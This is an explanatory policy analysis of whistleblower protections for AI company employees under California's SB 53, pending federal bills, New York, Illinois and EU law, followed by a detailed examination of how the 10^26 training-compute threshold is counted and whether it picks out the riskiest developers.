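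The proposed penalties for retaliation are far heavier than California's. A company could be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company that took in $5 billion a year. A manager who willfully retaliated could face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety whistleblowers would be disclosing such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. The bill could easily lose some of its Republican support over the prison terms, and the revenue-based fine would probably be enough to make a company careful.

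Gitau and colleagues also ask for court orders that would keep a worker in her job while her case continues. The bill already provides part of this, because the aviation procedure it borrows lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before a full hearing. A worker might still wait months for the department to act.

The last major amendment would protect some disclosures to the public. A worker would be protected if her earlier report had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or evidence being hidden. Gitau and colleagues present this as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could move quickly and the public would still hear about dangers. They would exclude classified information, but they should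 also exclude hazardous technical details, because instructions for making a pathogen can be dangerous without being classified.

They want Congress to pass the bill even if it rejects these changes. If Congress accepts only a few, it should delete "failure to appropriately respond" and cover evaluators, since those changes determine whether some of the best-informed people can use the law.

### Two attempts to get around the committee

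The bill had support from both parties from the start. MeriTalk reported in May 2025 that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would lead the House version. Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also wrote that the amendment strengthens the original bill by adding contractors, but the original already covers them.

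Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In one case, described in News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to John Kennedy's bill requiring an emergency off switch for advanced AI. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. His argument is reasonable against requiring an off switch for every AI system, but weak against protecting whistleblowers, who could help Congress understand the technology.

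Grassley's shortcut didn't make his bill law either. In October the website of the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit campaigning for the bill, described it as "pending house approval." That could suggest the Senate had passed it, but Legal 500's later account mentions only Grassley's attempt.

In November, lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defense bill, mainly on chip exports, and it remained a possible way to pass the whistleblower protections. If the final version leaves out the whistleblower amendment, supporters will have to start again in January in a Congress that Democrats control. Three of the whistleblower bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt its chances.

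Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a separate bill on October 9 that would help some of the same people. It covers those who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so the bill would help an employee who knew that an AI company was lying to its customers about safety. It would probably do less for the tester, whose company has simply released a dangerous product.

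### Could Congress displace SB 53?

Several federal proposals would preempt, or override, state AI laws. They could weaken California's protections even if they never mentioned whistleblowers.

The best known is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would make the largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The draft also protects whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues say that, like Grassley's bill, it uses a reasonable-belief standard, protects reports inside and outside the company and bars forced arbitration, though they are less enthusiastic about the draft overall.

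Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. The draft's preemption clause would block state laws on how companies build AI models. It would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The clause would not affect state rules on how people use AI or general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

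It isn't clear that this would override SB 53's ban on retaliation. California could argue that the ban is part of its Labor Code and that a rule against firing a tester doesn't govern how anyone builds a model. A company would reply that the ban applies only to frontier developers, which makes it an AI rule rather than a general employment law. California has the better argument, but a company facing an expensive lawsuit would still have good reason to challenge it. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that preserves state whistleblower laws.

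Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, is safer from preemption because it covers employers in every industry, but preemption could still make it less useful. If Congress displaced SB 53's transparency rules and put nothing in their place, a programmer whose company skipped a promised safety test might have no violation to report. If the FRONTIER Act replaced them with similar federal duties, section 1102.5 would protect her again because it also covers violations of federal law, and so would Grassley's bill.

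By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. This version would be much less likely to preempt SB 53, although it is hard to tell which law is more stringent when one protects more people and another offers an anonymous channel.

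A Senate proposal described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would go further, giving AI companies a duty of care and overriding state AI laws. A draft that Anthropic circulated would also bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents. The podcast host Rob Wiblin criticized that draft and thought it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the preemption language. Even if both drafts leave the ban on retaliation in place, they could remove the duties that employees can report a company for breaking.

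### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower clause, even after the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. The omission matters less than it would in California, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger. Section 740 also protects workers who report that their employer has broken the law. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, this will cover reports that a large developer has violated the Act's requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

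In September 2026 New York's Attorney General called for tips about AI companies. Section 740 could protect a worker who responded, because the Attorney General's office is a public body. But the section normally requires workers to try to notify a supervisor first, so someone who sent a tip without doing that could unknowingly lose the protection.

Illinois also enacted a frontier law in 2026. The state's general whistleblower act already lets employees report a danger directly to a government agency, so they don't depend on the frontier law for that right. The general act also covers violations of state and federal law, so once the frontier law's duties are in force, employees can report their company if they believe in good faith that it has broken them.

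### The European Union

The EU protects AI whistleblowers through its general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, rather than a separate law for AI. The directive sets minimum standards that member countries had to write into their own laws by December 2021. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, finance and data protection. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to breaches of that act.

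The directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people working for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report, and organizations connected with the whistleblower through work. Canceling a business contract can count as retaliation. If a developer dropped a testing firm because one of the firm's employees had gone to the authorities, both the employee and the firm could have a claim under the directive, but not under Grassley's bill.

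Unlike New York or Illinois, the directive doesn't generally protect reports of lawful dangers. This matters less in Europe because the AI Act regulates the dangers themselves. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," a category that usually begins at 10^25 operations, must assess and mitigate that risk. Releasing a model whose safeguards against helping with biological weapons are easy to bypass could well breach this duty. A tester in Paris could therefore report the release as a suspected breach, while a tester in San Francisco would have to show that it posed a catastrophic risk. The directive also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without strictly violating it.

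She would need reasonable grounds to believe her information was true. She could report inside the company, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, which lets people report and answer follow-up messages anonymously. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialized in AI, and Karl Koch, a co-author, advised the office on it. The tool was open for more than eight months before Article 87 applied. During that time, the directive protected people who used the tool only if their reports also fell into one of its older fields.

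European law also protects some disclosures to the public, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill does. Normally the whistleblower must first report to an outside authority, which has three months to respond, or up to six in justified cases. If the authority takes no appropriate action, she may go public. She may do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an outside report would probably lead to retaliation or fail, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. These conditions closely resemble those Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt.

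The tester in Paris could argue that a model already on sale, with weak safeguards against helping a bioterrorist, meets the test of imminent danger. She would be wise to leave the instructions out of her interview. The directive shields her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and a journalist can understand that the safeguards failed without seeing the instructions.

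Under the EU directive, a worker who is punished after reporting has to show only that she made a protected report and suffered harm. Her employer must then prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. American workers have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and California's 90-day presumption helps only those who are punished soon after reporting. The directive also voids waivers and forced arbitration agreements. But it leaves penalties and much of the detail on compensation to each country, so workers in some countries may recover much less than workers in others.

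The protection also has geographical limits. Britain has left the EU, so Google DeepMind's staff in London must rely on British law. A tester in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but if her employer fired her in California, she would be unlikely to get her job back under the directive.

### The laws compared

The table shows the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois, since those are the ones that protect reports of lawful dangers there.

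| | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | What a worker can win | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Covered employees | Dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of the transparency act | Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Legal fees and temporary court orders; probably damages | Over 10^26 operations |
| Federal: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal violations, failures to respond to a danger, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company with authority | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees | No compute threshold; security lapses must involve state-of-the-art AI |
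| New York: section 740 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after trying to notify the employer | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | None |
| Illinois: general whistleblower act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | Job back, back pay, damages | None |
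| EU: Directive 2019/1937 with Article 87 | Almost anyone with a work connection, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company channels, national authorities, the AI Office, and the public under conditions | Compensation and other remedies under national law | None for protection; systemic-risk duties usually begin at 10^25 operations |

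## Where does the 10^26 threshold come from, and how is it counted?

California's figure of 10^26 operations first appeared in an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting its weights, and how it had performed in safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the order as the first real example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

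The threshold was higher than the amount of computing used to train any model then on the market. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, or roughly a fifth of the threshold. Almost a year after Biden's order, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that no publicly available model had reached 10^26.

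State Senator Scott Wiener put the same number in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had attacked such limits on a podcast, asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. (Biden's order only required reports, so it wouldn't have stopped anybody from training one.) Wiener defended the threshold in a letter to Horowitz's firm. He wrote that testers had already checked existing models for highly hazardous capabilities, so a threshold of 10^26 clearly exempted many models known to be incapable of critical harm. That is a good reason to put the line above GPT-4, but it doesn't explain why the line should be five times higher rather than three or twenty, and 10^26 was probably chosen as a convenient round number.

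### From SB 1047 to SB 53

An earlier version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that many in 2024. The second test would have covered developers who reached the same abilities with more efficient methods. An amendment removed this test, as the LessWrong post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* explains. The final bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices.

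The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. According to the text in AGORA, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute figures.

Newsom objected to the whole approach in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), where he questioned whether the threshold should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on the system's actual risks. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Biden's order had partly addressed this problem with a lower threshold for biological models, but neither SB 1047 nor SB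 53 did the same.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same number. The new law has no training-cost test and instead uses a developer's revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, only the legislature can change the definition, though the Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

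Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 can be reconciled. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so a badly placed threshold burdens them less than it would have under SB 1047, which could have forbidden them to release a model.

The Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025. The framework used it to identify "controlled models," which were subject to requirements (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration abandoned those rules too, so the threshold, which began as a temporary federal measure, is now mainly found in state law.

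### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least that many to train, from developers including Meta, the French company Mistral and the oil company Aramco. Only two of the 33 had an estimate above 10^26.

The EU's threshold is also easier to override. European regulators presume that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. Regulators can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering, for example, its test results, the size of its training data or how many people use it. A panel of scientists can alert them to such models.

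In California, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, however dangerous it is, and a company whose model exceeds the threshold isn't exempt even if it proves the model is harmless. A fixed threshold is more predictable than a judgment about each model's danger. That should help an employee who is deciding whether to speak, but only if she can find out how much computing power her employer used.

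### The arithmetic

The 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations, but ABC News and the Assembly committee both described it as operations per second, which is a speed. The confusion is understandable because Biden's order also had a reporting threshold for computing clusters, set at a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

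A developer can estimate the total from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, most of which are the model's weights. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of one. The usual formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. It then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations for each.

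Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) operations, or about 10^26. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those. If the same model used 100 billion parameters for each token, it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The time needed to perform 10^26 operations depends on the chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is roughly right for an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of its maximum speed. A single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 29 days.

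SB 1047 would also have required a training run to cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the same 69 million chip-hours cost about $139 million, so this test would not have excluded a run of 10^26 operations. But if the price fell below about $1.44, the run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. Faster chips at the same hourly price would have had the same effect. As computing got cheaper, the bill would therefore have covered only larger and larger runs, a problem that SB 53 avoids.

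Training runs of this size are taking less and less time. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. On the same assumption about speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, enough for a run of 10^26 operations about every 15 hours.

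### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 counts the operations in a model's original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Developers use it to teach models to reason through problems and use software.

If the tester's company used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The model would cross the threshold two thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning.

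SB 53 may apply to the company earlier than that, because a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer when the original run began. If it only later decided to add reinforcement learning, the date is less clear. An employee who reports a danger before the total passes 10^26 may have to prove that her managers intended to pass it.

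Coverage then seems permanent, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A company that later trains only smaller models still can't retaliate. The whistleblower sections also define catastrophic risk to cover foundation models of any size, so a covered employee can report a danger from a small general-purpose model if her employer has trained a frontier model.

The law counts each model separately. A company might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then turn one copy into a coding model and another into a medical model, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations on each. It would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations altogether, but each model's total would be only 9.5 × 10^25, so neither would be a frontier model.

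### Unclear cases

An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. The format therefore doesn't change a total calculated from parameters and tokens, but an outsider who knows only a company's hardware needs to know the format to estimate the total. If 100,000 chips ran for 29 days, they performed about 10^26 operations at the 16-bit speed assumed above, but up to twice as many at the 8-bit speed.

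The law doesn't specify whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers sometimes delete intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the 6 in the formula to about 8, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula would actually take 1.2 × 10^26. The law refers to the computing power used in training, which favors counting the repeats.

Developers also discard some of the computation they perform. A company may run dozens of small experiments before it settles on a design, and the statute's phrase "the original training run" suggests that these don't count. It is harder to say how to count a run that goes wrong partway. Suppose engineers discover an error after 4 × 10^25 operations, return to a copy they saved at 2 × 10^25, and perform another 7 × 10^25 to finish the model. The finished model reflects 9 × 10^25 operations, which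 is below the threshold, but the chips have performed 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. A court could reasonably use either total.

Many developers train partly on synthetic data, such as text written by another model. Producing it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model would use 10^25 operations to write 5 trillion tokens. SB 53 doesn't mention these operations, but the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation as part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model's practice attempts are part of the training procedure, so SB 53 almost certainly counts the operations that produce them.

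The most important gap concerns companies that modify somebody else's model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can continue the training. A start-up could download a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and use another 2 × 10^25 to make it better at biology. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use." If that covers only the computing each company did itself, neither company is a frontier developer, because each used fewer than 10^26 operations.

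A judge who read the law liberally might attribute the whole total to the start-up, but the wording weighs against that reading. A tester at the start-up would probably have no protection under SB 53, even if the start-up had made the model far more dangerous. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning that would have settled some of these cases, but SB 53 has none.

### Who is above the line

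California publishes no list of frontier developers, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Companies' transparency reports must include a model's release date and the languages it supports, but they don't have to include the number of operations used to train it.

The Institute for Law & AI found that, as of January 26, 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI counted as large. The finding about size is doubtful because SB 53 includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and xAI had merged in March 2025 with the social network X, whose yearly revenue almost certainly exceeds $500 million. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could also include major investors, though the statute requires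 control, so an investor with a small stake wouldn't count.

Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 show how uncertain the totals are:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but preliminary |

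When a company discloses too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Epoch underestimated GPT-4.5's compute by that factor, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible, so Anthropic could have been above or below the threshold.

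Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its database above 10^26. The paper projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These projections don't count later training on an existing model as a new model, so they could miss a company that passes the threshold through reinforcement learning.

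In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. The reason is probably secrecy more than a lack of larger models. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an informal online analysis, suggests that the original training runs for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took 10 to 25 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Given Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that would be roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 operations.

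*My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher estimate of about 10^27 operations each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40 percent of maximum speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar figure, 1.3 × 10^27, as the probable total for Mythos 5. Both estimates are based on the capacity of the companies' hardware, and the companies haven't confirmed them. But an estimate of 10^27 would have to be more than ten times too high for the true figure to fall below California's threshold.

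Newer models don't always take more computing power to train. According to Transformer, an AI news site, OpenAI used less for GPT-5's initial training than for its predecessor's. The law would still cover OpenAI if an earlier model had already crossed the threshold.

By now OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly qualify. Meta probably does too, since Epoch AI includes it among the leading developers whose computing capacity it tracks, but the evidence about Meta's individual models is weaker. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists Meta, Microsoft and others among five to eight companies the law covers. It also wrongly describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. GPT-4's training run was already within a factor of five of the threshold, and Grok-3's passed it before SB 53 became law.

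A company's own documents can be better evidence than outsiders' estimates. Anthropic published a safety framework specifically for SB 53 in December 2025, a month before the Institute left the company off its list. But a framework doesn't prove that a company has crossed the threshold, because the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, as the California Legislature noted in SB 53.

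The tester's most useful evidence is the notice of her rights that SB 53 requires. If she has received one, her company considers itself a frontier developer. If she hasn't, she could ask the legal department how much computing power the company has used, but the question might make her managers suspect she is planning a report.

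## Does training compute pick out the right employers?

California wanted SB 53 to cover the companies whose models might cause a catastrophe, and it used training compute as a proxy for that danger. Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that models trained with more compute are generally better at predicting unseen text, and that models that predict better are usually more capable. More capable models can in turn do more harm, because criminals can use them for harder tasks and more people come to depend on them.

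None of these steps is fully reliable. Models have become worse at a few tasks as they grew, and some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise describes compute as a less direct indicator of risk than a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide.

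Heim and Koessler defend compute mainly because it is practical. A company has to plan a large training run carefully, so it can estimate the total compute before it starts, whereas nobody can test the model until it exists. A company might adjust a model to get a particular score on a test without making it much less useful, but cutting compute and changing nothing else makes the model worse. The firm that rents out the chips can also check the total without seeing the training data or the model's design.

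Training with more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic rental price for chips, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024 and 10^25 cost about $7 million. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and most start-ups.

Heim and Koessler compare the threshold with a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose. The size of a platform's audience helps regulators decide where to look first, even though a large audience doesn't prove that the platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should work the same way, as an "initial filter" that leads to closer examination. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also gives this as the main reason for using one.

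### The same ability for less compute

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. One reason is that better designs and training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Suppose that training a model to give expert help with a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations today, and that this number falls threefold a year. After two years, a company could train an equally dangerous model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the original compute, and doing so wouldn't bring the company under SB 53.

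Threefold is at the low end of the range in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from August that cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a 2024 study that found a rate of roughly 2 to 6. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
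|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the highest rate, two years from now a single server with eight H100 chips could do the necessary training in about 100 days. At the threefold rate, a company would still need 10,000 chips for about a month.

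The highest estimates deserve some suspicion because this kind of progress is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that if a model matches another's ability one month later with a fifth of the compute, carelessly assuming the same gain every month could produce an estimated improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

The gains may also be smaller for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that pattern continues, a small start-up would gain less from new methods than OpenAI would, and developers below the threshold would reach dangerous abilities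 more slowly than the averages suggest.

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, a company that SB 53 was meant to cover. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art, and some took far fewer operations, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

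xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Less than two years later, Anthropic was releasing more capable models trained with less than a quarter as much compute. That implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell at least 2.3-fold a year, and probably a good deal more, since the newer models could also do more. The comparison is rough because the Grok-3 figure is an outside estimate and xAI may have been unusually wasteful with compute.

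Anthropic's staff probably still have SB 53's protection. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and a commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have passed it. But McCandlish's statement makes this less certain than it seemed from the size of Anthropic's data centers.

It also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that the exact way of counting operations isn't critical because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a company whose largest run came in 25% below the threshold would be expected to cross it with a run two and a half months later. But disputes about how to count matter a lot if a company can stay near the frontier with models that fall just short of the threshold, instead of soon passing it by a wide margin.

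OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. In November 2026 the company published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

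OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model, so this doesn't show that training efficiency has improved seven times as quickly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, without separating their effects. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) plausibly suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case, the sharp fall may be partly a one-time catch-up. Even so, it shows that a developer's progress can speed up abruptly, while California's threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it.

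The falling price of using AI models is not evidence of how many operations it takes to train a dangerous ability, because a company can charge less per question by running a smaller model, buying better chips or accepting a lower profit. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years on chips used for machine learning. At that rate, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $35 million by 2026. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to afford to cross the threshold, and better training methods will let other companies build dangerous models without crossing it.

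### What the total leaves out

Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that developers usually spent about 1 percent as much compute on fine-tuning as on the original training run. Yet improvements made after that run could raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore use another 5 × 10^23 for fine-tuning and perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27. Its official total would still be only about half of California's threshold.

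They recommended counting only the original training run, partly because the later stages used so little compute. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which was the better choice for a law meant to last. But the law gives every operation the same weight, even though some clearly add more to a model's abilities than others.

Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, show how much the later stages of training can add. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three OpenAI models have nearly the same pretraining loss (0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3), but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement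 learning.

OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 followed this pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and also attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for its predecessor's. However, thezvi also notes that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

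A reasoning model works through a problem at length in writing before it answers, and it often does better when it can work longer. A company can also run many copies on the same problem and keep the best result. SB 53 doesn't count this computing because it happens after training. Suppose a model gives useless advice about a pathogen after ten minutes but a workable plan after a week. Its training total is the same in both cases. Legislators couldn't easily fix this by adding the two kinds of computing together, because the amount of training that a given amount of later computing can replace may vary with the task, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes.

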